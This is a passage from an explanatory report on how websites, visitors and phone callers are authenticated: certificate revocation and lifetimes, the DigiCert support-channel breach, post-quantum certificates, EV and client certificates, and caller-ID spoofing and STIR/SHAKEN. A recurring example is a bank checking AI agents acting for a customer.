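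Revoking them all at once would have produced lists of more than 600 megabytes, enough to disrupt the checks on good certificates. Microsoft instead planned to revoke them in weekly batches from 28 May to 15 November, and conceded that many would expire first. One participant in the public discussion compared the rule to recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual. Another asked how Microsoft could expect to remain trusted, since Entrust's removal had begun with a similar event. The washing-machine comparison is fair for this fault, but Microsoft would have been just as slow with a dangerous one. It had considered revoking the CAs that issued the certificates, which would have needed only a short list, but had no spare CAs ready for customers to move to.

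### Free certificates and shorter lifetimes

If browsers can't reliably learn that a CA has revoked a certificate, the certificate can at least expire soon. That wasn't practical while people ordered and installed certificates by hand. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, issued its first free certificate in September 2015 and automated the work with a protocol called ACME:

1. A program on the website's server asks the CA for a certificate for, say, example.com.
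2. The CA replies with a random value.
3. The program puts the value at an agreed address on the site, or in the domain's entry in the internet's directory.
4. The CA looks for the value there. If it finds it, whoever made the request controls the site or the domain, and the CA issues the certificate.
5. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

ACME checks that an applicant controls a domain name, but nobody at the CA looks at a business licence, so a thief who registers a domain name resembling that of Maria's bank can get a valid certificate for it.

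Encryption spread quickly after that. At the start of 2016, about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. By Let's Encrypt's figures, the share reached 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020, the month Let's Encrypt issued its billionth certificate. Besides the free certificates, Google encouraged the change by ranking encrypted sites higher in its search results and, in 2018, starting to label all unencrypted pages "not secure" in Chrome. But it would have been hard to put that label on small sites while a certificate still cost money and took an afternoon to set up. A bank that wants every agent to carry a credential would likewise do well to make credentials easy to get before it turns away agents without one.

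By September 2025, Let's Encrypt accounted for about 47% of unexpired certificates, according to Unmitigated Risk. In April that year, certificate authorities and browser makers voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of a website certificate in stages. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. A site will then need about eight certificates a year.

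A 47-day limit would have largely solved Microsoft's problem. The last of its affected certificates dated from 21 April 2025, so all of them would have expired by 7 June, ten days after the first batch of revocations. The limit would have helped much less with DigiNotar, because an attacker who is ready to use a certificate at once can still use it for up to 47 days. The intruder made the false Google certificate on 10 July 2011, so a 47-day certificate would have lasted until 26 August, only three days before the attack ended.

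### A break-in through customer support

Automated checks do not protect the rest of a CA's business. In April 2026 an intruder obtained 27 certificates from DigiCert through its customer support. The published accounts are based on DigiCert's own report, filed on Mozilla's tracker as Bug 2033170. NewMaxx (2026) retells it in detail in *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)*.

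On 2 April someone posing as a customer used DigiCert's support chat to send a file that supposedly contained a screenshot but actually contained a malicious program. Security software blocked four attempts to deliver it, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer. DigiCert discovered that infection the next day and concluded that it had contained the attack, but it had missed the infection of a second analyst's computer. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) noted that DigiCert's report first described the security software on that computer as "absent, degraded, or non-reporting", then corrected this to not installed.

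The analysts could view a customer's account as the customer saw it, but they couldn't place or manage orders. The view included a code for each approved order that the customer had not yet collected, and anyone with that code could collect the certificate. The intruder collected 27 code-signing certificates this way, which identify the publisher of a program rather than a website, and used them to sign malware that steals data.

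DigiCert had closed its investigation when outsiders began to report malware signed with valid DigiCert certificates. Their reports accounted for 11 of the 27 certificates and led the company to the second computer on 14 April. DigiCert revoked all 27, and another 33 whose codes the intruder might have seen. CT could not have exposed the problem, because browsers require logging only for website certificates. According to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack*, DigiCert has since hidden the codes from support staff and restricted the file types people can send through the chat.

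DigiCert had already approved the real customers' orders, so more careful checks on applicants would not have helped. NewMaxx recommends that staff who only need to view an account never see anything that lets them act on it. Maria's bank could make the same mistake by letting its call-centre clerks see the code that confirms an agent's authority, because anyone who took over a clerk's computer could then use the code.

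### Replacing the signatures themselves

All of these safeguards assume that nobody can work out a private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do that for RSA and for elliptic-curve signatures, a newer method with much shorter keys. No such computer exists yet, but in 2024 NIST published post-quantum standards based on mathematics that should withstand one. But a signature under ML-DSA, one of these standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, the common elliptic-curve type, and each connection needs several. Swapping in the new signatures without other changes would push the opening exchange between browser and site past 10 kilobytes and break about 5% of connections, according to Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026).

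Google announced in March 2026 that Chrome would use Merkle Tree Certificates instead. A CA can gather millions of certificates into a tree like the one in the four-certificate example and sign only the tree head. Browsers can fetch the signed heads in advance, so a site needs to send only its certificate and a proof that it is in the tree. For four million certificates, the proof is 22 digests of 32 bytes each, or 704 bytes, which is less than a third of the size of one ML-DSA signature. It also shows the browser that the certificate is already in a public tree, whereas an SCT is only a log operator's promise to add it to one.

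Let's Encrypt chose the same design in June. Apple's rules followed in September and limit these certificates to seven days (Ivezic, 2026, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*). Google expects CAs to offer them very early in 2027.

The change became more urgent on 2 December 2026, when three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

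Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. Researchers at each company had been testing unreleased models in recent months and independently found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they are not new. The companies reported them to the US government, and the agencies' announcement referred to them. According to the statement, they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They are unrelated to the papers Anthropic had just published on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum methods. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

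The companies did not name any algorithm, describe their methods, give exact dates for the discoveries or say whether the weaknesses concern signatures, encryption or both. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the findings break a system completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

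In response, the Chrome team announced on 3 December, in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), that the browser would stop trusting P-256 CA keys from 15 March 2027. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, explains that CAs can switch to RSA or to P-384, a larger elliptic curve. The larger curve would add little protection against a quantum computer, since experts expected one to break both curves at about the same time. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography code, had already read the NSA's guidance as a warning about 256-bit curves, and Hurst thinks Chrome's rule supports him. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has confirmed it. If it is right, and the weakness is serious enough, an attacker could one day work out a CA's private key and issue certificates without breaking into the CA's systems.

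Hurst found P-256 keys in 340 CA certificates, which belong to eight of the 43 companies in Chrome's root program. About 23% of all unexpired website certificates depend on them, or 25% by Google's count, and Google's own CA issued most of those. Site owners should barely notice the change, because nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline and most will be renewed by a hosting company or CA. The change is harder for the CAs, which have less than 15 weeks to move to new keys. Google's CA has no elliptic-curve alternative to P-256 in place.

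## Certificates that name companies and visitors

An ordinary website certificate shows that its holder controls a domain name, but it doesn't identify the holder or the visitor. Certificate authorities (CAs) have also issued extended validation (EV) certificates, which name the company behind a site, and client certificates, which identify the visitor. The cryptography works in both, but consumers took little notice of EV certificates and rarely used client certificates. An agent's credential would have to combine the two, because the agent is a visitor and the bank wants to know which company operates it.

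### The company name in the address bar

EV certificates arrived in 2007. Before issuing one, a CA has to verify that the applicant is a legal entity with a physical and business presence, according to The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019). The checks took days or weeks, and the certificate cost more than an ordinary one. Browsers showed the company's legal name next to the web address, often in green, so Maria could look for her bank's name before typing her password. The checks were meant to stop a phishing site, which imitates a real site to collect passwords, from getting a certificate in the bank's name.

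Jackson, Simon and colleagues tested the display on 27 people in September 2006, when it was new (*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, 2007). The participants first logged in to the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites, then followed links to 12 sites and judged whether each was real or fake. One group saw the green address bar and read Microsoft's help page about it, a second saw the bar without any explanation, and a third never saw it. Some of the fakes had lookalike addresses, such as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Others showed a picture of a browser window, with a false address bar, inside the web page.

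The false windows fooled people 63% of the time and the lookalike addresses 48% of the time. The green bar didn't help people spot either fake, and nobody in the second group reported using its colour. The group that had read the help page fell for the false windows more often than the group that never saw the green bar. The help page also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers expected a warning on every fake site, so they trusted sites without one. When the browser showed a warning, lookalike addresses fooled people 11% of the time.

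With 27 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hallam-Baker (2007), who worked for VeriSign, replied that the results showed a problem with the browser's display, not with the idea of EV certificates. On the other hand, the participants knew they were looking for fakes, so they were probably more careful than people doing their everyday banking.

Twelve years later, *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reported a Google experiment large enough to settle most of the doubt about sample size. For two weeks, Chrome hid the company name from 1% of its users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of browsers in each group. If people relied on the name, those who no longer saw it should have become more cautious on sites with EV certificates. Instead, they submitted forms at almost the same rate as those who saw it (43.49%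 against 43.45%) and accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a credit card number about as often (55.9% against 55.5%). They also did not leave the pages any sooner.

The only clear difference was that people who saw the name clicked more often to open a panel of details about the site, on 0.25% of page loads compared with 0.02% for people who didn't see it. Few did anything in the panel, so many of the clicks may have been accidents. One of the 20 most popular EV sites also lost some traffic when the name disappeared, though the researchers couldn't rule out ordinary variation in how much people browsed. The experiment did not cover people who are already suspicious of a site and look for the name to check it.

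### A second Stripe, Inc

In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll showed a different weakness by registering a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and getting an EV certificate for it from Comodo, the CA whose reseller an attacker had broken into in 2011. The well-known payment company of the same name is registered in Delaware. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes Carroll as saying that he spent less than an hour on the whole process. Willison (2017) gives the cost as $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate. Safari at the time showed only the company name and hid the web address (Willison, 2017), so an attacker with such a certificate would not have needed a lookalike address.

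Every statement in Carroll's certificate was true. Each US state runs its own company register (Typewritten, *Final part of phishing with EV*), so registering a name in Delaware doesn't reserve it in Kentucky. Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018 because its rules forbid impersonation. It then apologised, saying the revocation was a mistake because Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone (Comodo CA, 2018). By April another CA had issued a certificate for the Kentucky company. Hardeman (2018) was appalled and started a discussion, in which Ryan Sleevi, then an engineer at Google, replied that issuing the certificate fully complied with the EV rules.

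Browsers showed a country code beside the company name, but it would not have distinguished two American companies, and it might not have helped with foreign ones either. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the US and Britain a PayPal or HSBC login page, in some cases with a Mexican, Russian or Brazilian code next to the company name. The wrong code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and no more than 8% in any group noticed it. One person who did notice wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." Genuine names can confuse people too. The budgeting site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc.", which means little to a customer who knows only Mint.

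### Why browsers removed the name

Apple dropped the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome moved it into the details panel in September 2019, and Firefox followed in October. The Chrome Security UX team explained that the name didn't protect users as intended, took up valuable space and could be confusing. It conceded that no single study had proved the display useless or beyond improvement.

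Entrust (2019), which sold EV certificates, objected that users should be able to tell easily whom they are dealing with. It added that anti-phishing services use EV to judge whether a site is safe, and that European payment rules would require certificates built on it. When Thayer (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, announced Mozilla's decision, Jakob Bohm, chief information officer of a Danish software company, demanded that Mozilla reverse it. He argued that the display's only weakness was the missing state and city, which removing the name did nothing to fix. Peter Gutmann, a security researcher, answered that a decade of data showed no benefit except to the CAs' income. He compared VeriSign's EV checks in 2008 with those it had promised for its Class 3 certificates in 1996, before cheap certificates drove prices down, and found them practically identical.

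Gutmann and the browser makers had the better evidence about how people behave, but the user studies don't refute Entrust's point about anti-phishing services, because software doesn't overlook a name or get used to seeing it. A bank's software could compare an operator's country, state and company registration number with a list every time an agent connects. It should not match on the company name alone, because the Kentucky company named Stripe would then pass.

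Removing the name also left users with only the web address, which many of them misread. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 people a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, an address that belongs to tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the site, 85% said it was Google. Six alternative ways of displaying the address did not significantly change whether people felt comfortable logging in.

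### What people thought the padlock meant

Many people relied on the padlock instead. In the survey with the wrong country codes, between 16% and 35% of the people in each group who explained their answers said they felt comfortable because of the padlock or another sign of encryption. No more than 2% mentioned the EV certificate. CircleID's *Truth in Web Digital Identity?* (2020) complained that most people take the lock to mean they have reached the right company, and compared this to caller ID spoofing, in which a caller displays a false number. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, because a spoofed number is false, while a phishing site's certificate for paypa1.com certifies only that the site controls that domain, which is true.

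Once certificates were free, phishers got them as easily as everyone else. The security firm PhishLabs found encrypted connections on about half of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2018 and on 84% by the end of 2020. The padlock on those sites correctly showed that nobody else on the network could read a visitor's password as it was sent to the phisher.

By then Google had begun to phase out the padlock. Chrome removed the word "Secure" from beside it in 2018, and slides by Thompson and colleagues show a plain address as the eventual aim. In 2023 Google reported that only 11% of participants in its research correctly understood what the padlock meant. That September Chrome replaced it with an icon of two sliders, which suggests settings and doesn't imply that the site is trustworthy. Chrome kept its warnings for unencrypted pages, in line with the researchers' advice to interrupt users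 when something is wrong instead of expecting them to notice a reassuring symbol.

If a bank put a green "verified agent" badge on its clerks' screens, they would probably misread it, as people misread the browser padlock. The badge might mean only that the bank had identified the operator, but a busy clerk could easily take it to mean that Maria had approved the request. Phone companies face a similar risk with verified caller names. It would be safer for the bank's software to check the grant and block the form when a request falls outside it.

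### How a visitor can use a certificate

Client certificates use the same cryptography in the other direction. If Maria had one, logging in to her bank would go like this:

1. The bank's server sends its own certificate and asks the browser for one.
2. The browser sends Maria's certificate, which contains her public key.
3. The browser uses her private key to sign a digest of the messages exchanged so far, which include fresh random numbers.
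4. The bank checks the signature and the certificate chain, then looks up which customer the certificate belongs to.

The private key never leaves Maria's computer, so a phishing site can't collect it as it would a password. A signature made for the phishing site won't work at the real bank either, because the messages in the connection to the bank are different.

Jackson and colleagues noted in 2007 that client certificates could solve password theft but were difficult to use and not widespread. Maria would first have to obtain and install a certificate. Her browser would then interrupt her with a list of certificates to choose from, often with baffling names. If she bought a new phone, she would have to export the private key from her computer and import it to the phone, or start again. She might also lose some privacy, because any site that received her certificate could recognise her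 by it. Until 2018, the standard protocol sent the certificate unencrypted, so people watching the network could recognise her too. Passkeys, a newer replacement for passwords, avoid most of these problems by creating a separate key for each site and copying the keys between a user's devices.

These drawbacks hardly matter between machines, because an administrator installs the certificate once and there is no user to confuse or track. Engineers call this arrangement mutual TLS because both sides present certificates under TLS, the successor to SSL. Microsoft Teams and some mail systems use it for some connections between servers. Companies also use client certificates from their own private CAs to admit staff to Wi-Fi and internal networks, according to Encryption Consulting's *Understanding Chrome's Root Program Policy v1.8*.

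An agent is a program, so it could use a client certificate without any of Maria's difficulties. Its operator might have obtained a free certificate for agents.example.com and presented it to every bank and shop that accepted certificates from public CAs. But public CAs are now withdrawing the certificates that can be used this way.

### Chrome's rule against mixed uses

Each certificate lists its permitted uses. For years, many public website certificates permitted both server authentication, which proves a site's identity to a visitor, and client authentication, which proves a visitor's identity to a site. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) required website certificates issued from 15 June 2026 to omit client authentication. *Version 1.8* (2026) postponed the requirement to 15 March 2027 and kept the June date only for newly disclosed intermediate certificate authorities.

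Most large CAs acted early. *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* (Ristić, 2025) reported that DigiCert and Sectigo stopped issuing client certificates from their public web roots in October 2025, and that Let's Encrypt was due to follow in February 2026. Ristić considers it sound to separate client certificates from website certificates, because software often fails to check a certificate's list of permitted uses, and a fault in one use can spread to another. In 2012, for example, the makers of the Flame malware exploited a Microsoft certificate system for remote logins to forge a certificate that could sign false Windows updates. Ristić suspects that Google mainly wanted to change the rules for websites without having to consider other users of the same roots.

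The change left some mail and chat servers without a public source of client certificates. Some developers responded by letting their software accept server-only certificates from visitors, which defeats the purpose of listing permitted uses.

### HARICA's two revocations

HARICA, a CA run by Greek universities, had copied the June 2026 deadline into its published policy. When Google postponed the deadline, HARICA's engineers updated their schedule, but nobody updated the policy. From 15 June, HARICA was therefore issuing certificates that violated its own policy, though Chrome's rules allowed them. It had issued 66,105 of these by the time an outsider reported the problem a month later, according to HARICA's *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS* (2026).

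None of the certificates was dangerous, but industry rules required HARICA to revoke them within five days. On 20 July it revoked 63,525 in 17 minutes, after signalling customers' renewal software to fetch replacements. Microsoft had needed months to revoke its far larger batch in 2025.

Google's Chrome team then read the same part of the policy and found a second discrepancy. According to the policy, each certificate would contain the address for revocation queries, but HARICA had stopped including it in March. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), a notice from the Czech academic network, warned that HARICA would revoke all its server certificates issued from 27 March to 20 July, including those that administrators had just installed to replace the first batch.

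HARICA traced both errors to keeping the same specification in two places, a document for people and a configuration for machines, and having staff copy changes from one to the other. Staff missed a chance to fix the first error on 10 July, when they updated the policy but put the new date in the wrong section. HARICA's automated checks tested certificates against industry rules but not against its own policy. It plans to generate the document, the configuration and the checks from a single definition by mid-2027. An agent's grant could go wrong in the same way if Maria reads "at most $1,000" on her screen while the bank's software enforces a separately entered limit, because someone could change one without updating the other.

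### Private certificates for agents

Google's policy doesn't apply to private CAs or stop a bank from accepting client certificates, so Maria's bank could run its own CA for agents. Maria would log in and approve her agent, the agent would create a key pair, and the bank would sign a certificate for the public key and link that certificate to a record of her limits. The bank would check the record each time the agent connected, so Maria could cancel the grant at once. The certificate would prove only which key the agent holds, so the bank would rely on its record for the principal, the scope and whether the grant is still in force.

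This works because Maria and the bank already know each other. A clinic that has never dealt with the bank has no reason to accept the bank's certificates. If 50 operators each ran a private CA and 1,000 clinics wanted to check all the operators' agents, the clinics would have to make 50,000 separate decisions to trust a CA. With one shared root, each operator and clinic would join once, for a total of 1,050 enrollments.

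Groups of companies can set up a shared root of this kind outside the browsers. DigiCert and X9, a US standards body for the financial industry, created one for financial institutions in 2025, and DigiCert has since offered it for other uses. But Ristić warns that such systems may not require public logging. Without it, an operator might never learn that a CA had issued a certificate in its name to someone else. A client certificate also needs an encrypted data connection, so it couldn't authenticate an agent that calls the bank's call centre on an ordinary phone line.

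## From unverified caller ID to signed phone calls

When an agent phones a bank's call centre, the clerk can see the caller's number before anyone speaks. For more than 30 years, the phone company that displayed the number had no way to check it. Many American phone companies now use a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN to sign the numbers on the calls they send, but the signature identifies the phone company, not the caller.

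### A number taken on trust

Caller ID became possible when phone companies built a separate signalling network that could carry the caller's number from one exchange to the next. The telecoms services company TNS (2025) dates the first trial to 1984, when BellSouth tested the service in Orlando to see how much revenue it might bring in. BellSouth chose not to trademark the name "Caller ID" so that other companies could use it.

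In September 1987, New Jersey's utilities board approved a two-year test of caller ID in an area with 194,000 customers, at $6.50 a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Bell Atlantic, whose subsidiary ran the test, later called itself the first American phone company to introduce caller ID, but TNS credits BellSouth with the first commercial launch, in Memphis in 1988. The service was popular, and Bell Atlantic's *Caller ID Marks 10th Birthday* put the company's subscribers at more than 2.6 million.

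Early critics of caller ID worried about callers' privacy. The 1990 Los Angeles Times article *Critics Hope to Disconnect New Technology That Displays Caller's Phone Number* reported fears that people would ignore calls from certain prefixes. Bell Atlantic let callers hide their number by dialling a short code first.

The caller's phone company usually knew which line a call came from and sent that line's number. Each company on the route passed the number on, and the last one displayed it, but none of them signed anything. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014) explains that this worked while the companies were few, easy to identify and within reach of the law.

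Internet telephony ended all three conditions. A business could now offer phone service without being a traditional carrier, even from another country. It could be a customer of one phone company while carrying calls for another, so the company that received a call often couldn't tell where the number had come from.

Most internet calls start with a request under a protocol called SIP. Its designers borrowed the "From" line from email and, as in email, the recipient had no way to verify it, according to *Causing a STIR* (2019), published by the internet standards body IETF. The IETF then added a second line that only trusted phone companies were supposed to fill in. But those companies passed calls to one another, and the recipient still couldn't tell who had written the line. Peterson and colleagues concluded that it was only as reliable as the least trustworthy company in the group. Web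 certificates also depended on the least trustworthy issuer, but a browser could see which issuer had signed a certificate.

Spoofing was most dangerous where a company treated the number as proof of identity. Some voicemail systems played a subscriber's messages without a password to anyone who seemed to be calling from the subscriber's phone. Peterson and colleagues mention the News International scandal in Britain, in which newspaper employees were accused of getting into voicemail this way. They also warn that spoofing could defeat some of the login checks banks relied on. According to a U.S. Senate hearing on a 2007 bill, criminals had already used spoofing to break into a bank account. Others posed as court officers, told people they had missed jury duty and demanded a fine by card.

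Robocallers, who place automated calls to huge numbers of people, can switch between numbers at random because they don't need to imitate anyone in particular. This makes their calls hard to block. To trace a call, investigators had to ask each phone company on the route who had handed it the call.

### Why a ban was not enough

Some callers have good reasons to display a number other than the one they are calling from. A doctor who calls a patient from a personal mobile may prefer to show the surgery's number, and a call centre shows the number of the company that hired it. Maria's agent might likewise call from its operator's equipment and display Maria's number with her consent. A ban on all substituted numbers would have outlawed these calls too.

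In the Truth in Caller ID Act, which became law on 22 December 2010, Congress therefore banned false caller ID only when the caller had ["intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value"]. A phone company can't tell a caller's intent from a call request, so it couldn't check for a violation while the phone was ringing. The law could help only after the call, if the authorities found the caller. Peterson and colleagues doubted that the law would deter people who were already committing other crimes.

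The Act also had gaps. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, rejected the Justice Department's request to impose extra verification duties on services that sell spoofing, according to Kelley Drye's *FCC Adopts Anti-Spoofing Rules Implementing Truth In Caller ID Act*. In 2011 the FCC asked Congress to extend the law to people outside the United States. Congress did so only in 2018, and the new rules followed in August 2019. By then the FCC (2019) estimated that malicious spoofing caused billions of dollars in harm a year.

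### The first signing standard

Engineers had been working on a technical solution since 2002. *SIP Identity* (Peterson and Jennings, 2006), a standard better known as RFC 4474, added two fields to the call request, one for a signature and one for the location of the signer's certificate. If Alice called from alice@example.com, a server at example.com would sign her request. The receiving side would fetch the certificate and check both that it was for example.com and that the signature was valid.

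Hardly anyone used it, because commercial services mostly identified callers by phone number and no recognised CA issued certificates for phone numbers. A phone company could get a certificate for its web domain, but that certificate didn't prove that a particular number belonged to the company or its customer. A caller whose phone company cooperated could therefore claim almost any number and still have a valid signature.

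The signature also covered too much, because it protected the entire body of the request, including the internet address where the other side should send the audio. Phone companies routinely rewrite such details where their networks meet, often for harmless technical reasons. Any change made the signature check fail, even on a legitimate call. If the call crossed an older phone network, the equipment at the far end built a new request and the original signature was lost.

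Another scheme, VIPR, tried to use the phone network to prove who held a number. An office phone system would place an ordinary call to a number, then go online to find whoever claimed that number and ask when the call had started and stopped. If the answer was right, the two sides could recognise each other in future. This couldn't verify a first call, and robocalls are usually first calls. A clinic that had never heard from Maria's agent would have had the same problem.

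### How a phone company signs a call

The engineers started again with an informal meeting in Washington on 31 May 2013. It led to STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited), a set of protocols whose core documents the IETF published in 2018. ATIS, a telecoms standards body, worked with the SIP Forum, an industry group, to develop SHAKEN, a set of rules for using those protocols on North American networks.

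Suppose Maria calls her bank from her mobile phone:

1. Her phone company chooses an attestation level, A, B or C, which grades how much it knows about the caller and the caller's right to the number.
2. It creates a PASSporT, a short piece of data containing Maria's number, the bank's number, the time, the attestation level and a code that helps to trace where the call came from. The PASSporT also gives the web address of the phone company's certificate.
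3. It signs the PASSporT with its private key and puts the result in the call request.
4. Any companies in between pass the signed PASSporT along with the call.
5. The bank's phone company fetches the certificate, checks that an approved CA issued it and uses the public key in it to check the signature. It also checks that the numbers match those in the call request and that the time is recent.
6. It can then use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

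A thief who copies the PASSporT can use it only to call the bank, and only for a short time, because it includes a timestamp. Companies that carry the call can also change other parts of the request without breaking the signature, whereas such changes could break the signature under RFC 4474.

The certificate names Maria's phone company, not Maria. In *STIR/SHAKEN*, a talk on the system's privacy flaws, Brown and Grubbs stress that it is not an identity system for callers. The bank learns which phone company vouched for the number, which makes a fraudulent call much easier to trace, but it doesn't learn whether Maria, her son or her agent is on the line. The signature also doesn't cover what anyone says during the call, so it would be the same whether the caller asked for the bank's opening hours or a new rent payment.

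The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice proposing new rules, describes the PASSporT as encrypted. That is misleading, because the signature only protects it from changes, and any company on the call's route can read it. Brown and Grubbs point out that the PASSporT is also lasting proof that one number called another, possibly a suicide hotline or an abortion clinic. In their small survey of 29 respondents from the FCC's database of phone companies, respondents kept these records for weeks or months, and 45% used an outside firm to sign or check calls. An agent that phones clinics for thousands of people would create the same kind of records.

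These signatures use P-256, so a serious weakness in that elliptic curve would affect them too.

STIR/SHAKEN also needs the call to travel over internet-based networks the whole way, because older circuit-switched networks cannot carry the PASSporT. Some companies get around this by sending the PASSporT separately to an online server, where the receiving company can collect it.

### What A, B and C mean

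A-level, or full, attestation requires three conditions. The signing company must be responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based phone network. It must have a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and be able to identify that customer. It must also have verified the customer's association with the displayed number. Maria's call meets all three conditions because her phone company has her account and gave her the number.

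B-level, or partial, attestation means the company meets the first two conditions but not the third. Suppose a clinic hires a call centre to remind patients of their appointments. The call centre buys its phone service from one company but displays the clinic's number, which a different company assigned. The call centre's phone company knows its customer but hasn't verified the customer's right to use that number, so it signs the call with a B, even though the call may be legitimate.

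C-level, or gateway, attestation is for a company that has no relationship with the caller, though the standards also allow it when a company can't meet the conditions for A or B. Suppose a call displaying Maria's number enters the United States from abroad. The American company that receives it knows only which foreign company handed it over, so it signs with a C. The caller could be Maria on holiday or somebody impersonating her.

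An A should therefore mean that the number is not spoofed, but not that the caller is honest. Its meaning also depends on what the phone company accepts as a verified association. The SHAKEN standard leaves that to each company's policy, and the FCC believes some have read this too broadly. In May 2026, it proposed that a customer's general promise to use only its own numbers should not count. An association would count as verified if the signing company assigned the number itself, or if the customer presented a delegate certificate, in which the company that assigned the number confirms the customer's right to use it. The FCC proposed accepting delegate certificates from smaller phone companies that use a larger one's network, and asked whether to extend this to ordinary businesses.

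The word "customer" is also ambiguous, because a phone company's customer may be a reseller. An agent's operator might buy phone service from a reseller, which buys it from the company that signs the calls. That company can then identify the reseller without knowing the operator, let alone Maria. The FCC wants the company that deals directly with the end user to choose the attestation level. But the end user of an agent's call might well be the operator, so even an honestly assigned A could leave the bank without any evidence about the principal.

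### Who may sign

Whoever designs a signing system has to decide whose signatures to accept. Peterson and colleagues wrote their requirements three years after the DigiNotar attack and named the hundreds of certificate authorities that web browsers trust as a serious weakness. They advised against letting several organisations claim authority over the same phone number. Authority should pass down a chain from the regulator to a phone company, then perhaps to a reseller and a customer, and become narrower at each step.

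In the American system, an industry body called the Governance Authority sets the rules and selects a Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv. The Policy Administrator approves the CAs and issues tokens to phone companies. A phone company shows its token to an approved CA to get a certificate, and must show it again to replace the certificate when it expires.

There were 11 approved CAs in April 2026. Under the same assumptions as for the web's 650 issuers, the yearly chance of a break-in at one or more of them would be about 1.1%, compared with 48% for the web. However, Brown and Grubbs call the Policy Administrator a single point of failure for the system and note that it has no equivalent of Certificate Transparency.

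To get a token, a phone company needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company number, and an entry in the FCC's robocall database certifying that it signs calls or follows a plan against robocalls. In the FCC's view, none of this tests whether the company is legitimate. The web's CAs faced a similar problem when a real company named Stripe, Inc, unrelated to the payments company Stripe, passed their checks.

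The Governance Authority can also revoke tokens, but it told the FCC that it had never permanently revoked one on its own initiative except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It had revoked some tokens after the FCC took action against the companies that held them, and it said that other companies had corrected their faults. The FCC knew of no CA that the Authority had suspended or removed, and suspected that the Authority relied on an overly formal complaints process and forgave too easily.

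Browser makers, which aren't run by the companies they discipline, have been much stricter, for example with Symantec and Entrust. In 2020 the FCC saw no need to take a role in governing STIR/SHAKEN, but its 2026 proposals would require the Governance Authority to vet phone companies and CAs more closely, investigate suspected misuse and report on its enforcement every quarter.

### The 2021 deadline and its exemptions

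Publishing a standard didn't oblige anyone to use it, as RFC 4474 had shown. Congress addressed this with the TRACED Act, which became law in December 2019. Under the Act, the FCC required phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN in the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, according to JSI's *FCC Mandates STIR/SHAKEN Implementation by June 2021*. The FCC also barred them from adding a separate charge for it to the bills of consumers and small businesses. On the day of the deadline, the FCC's *STIR/SHAKEN Broadly Implemented Starting Today* (2021) announced that the largest companies were using it.

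Many others had more time or no obligation at all:

- Companies with 100,000 or fewer lines had until 30 June 2023. The FCC later brought this forward by a year for small companies that relied on other firms' connections, because it thought they were a likelier source of illegal robocalls.
- Services that were about to close had until June 2022.
- Companies that couldn't get a token were exempt until they could. When FCC staff later reviewed the 338 companies claiming this exemption, they concluded that none had properly explained why it applied. Most had confused it with the exemption for resellers.
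- Resellers without control over the necessary network equipment didn't have to sign calls.
- Older networks that couldn't carry the signatures were exempt for as long as they remained in use. Their owners had to either upgrade them or work on another way to authenticate calls.

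## What call signing achieved between 2021 and 2026

In August 2026, five years after the FCC's deadline, just over half of the calls in one large sample arrived with a signature. Signatures help investigators find the company that put a call on the network, and blocking software can use them too. But some phone companies give an A, the highest attestation level, to calls with false numbers, and a fraudster who rents a number can get an A legitimately.

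### How many calls arrive signed

The August figure comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells software for signing calls and stopping robocalls, and its statistics cover calls that hundreds of phone companies using its products receive from other companies. It found signatures on 54.8% of these calls, the highest share since it began publishing monthly figures in April 2021. Of all the calls, 33.8% carried an A, 5.7% a B and 8.0% a C. These total 47.5%, and TransNexus does not account for the other 7.3 points.

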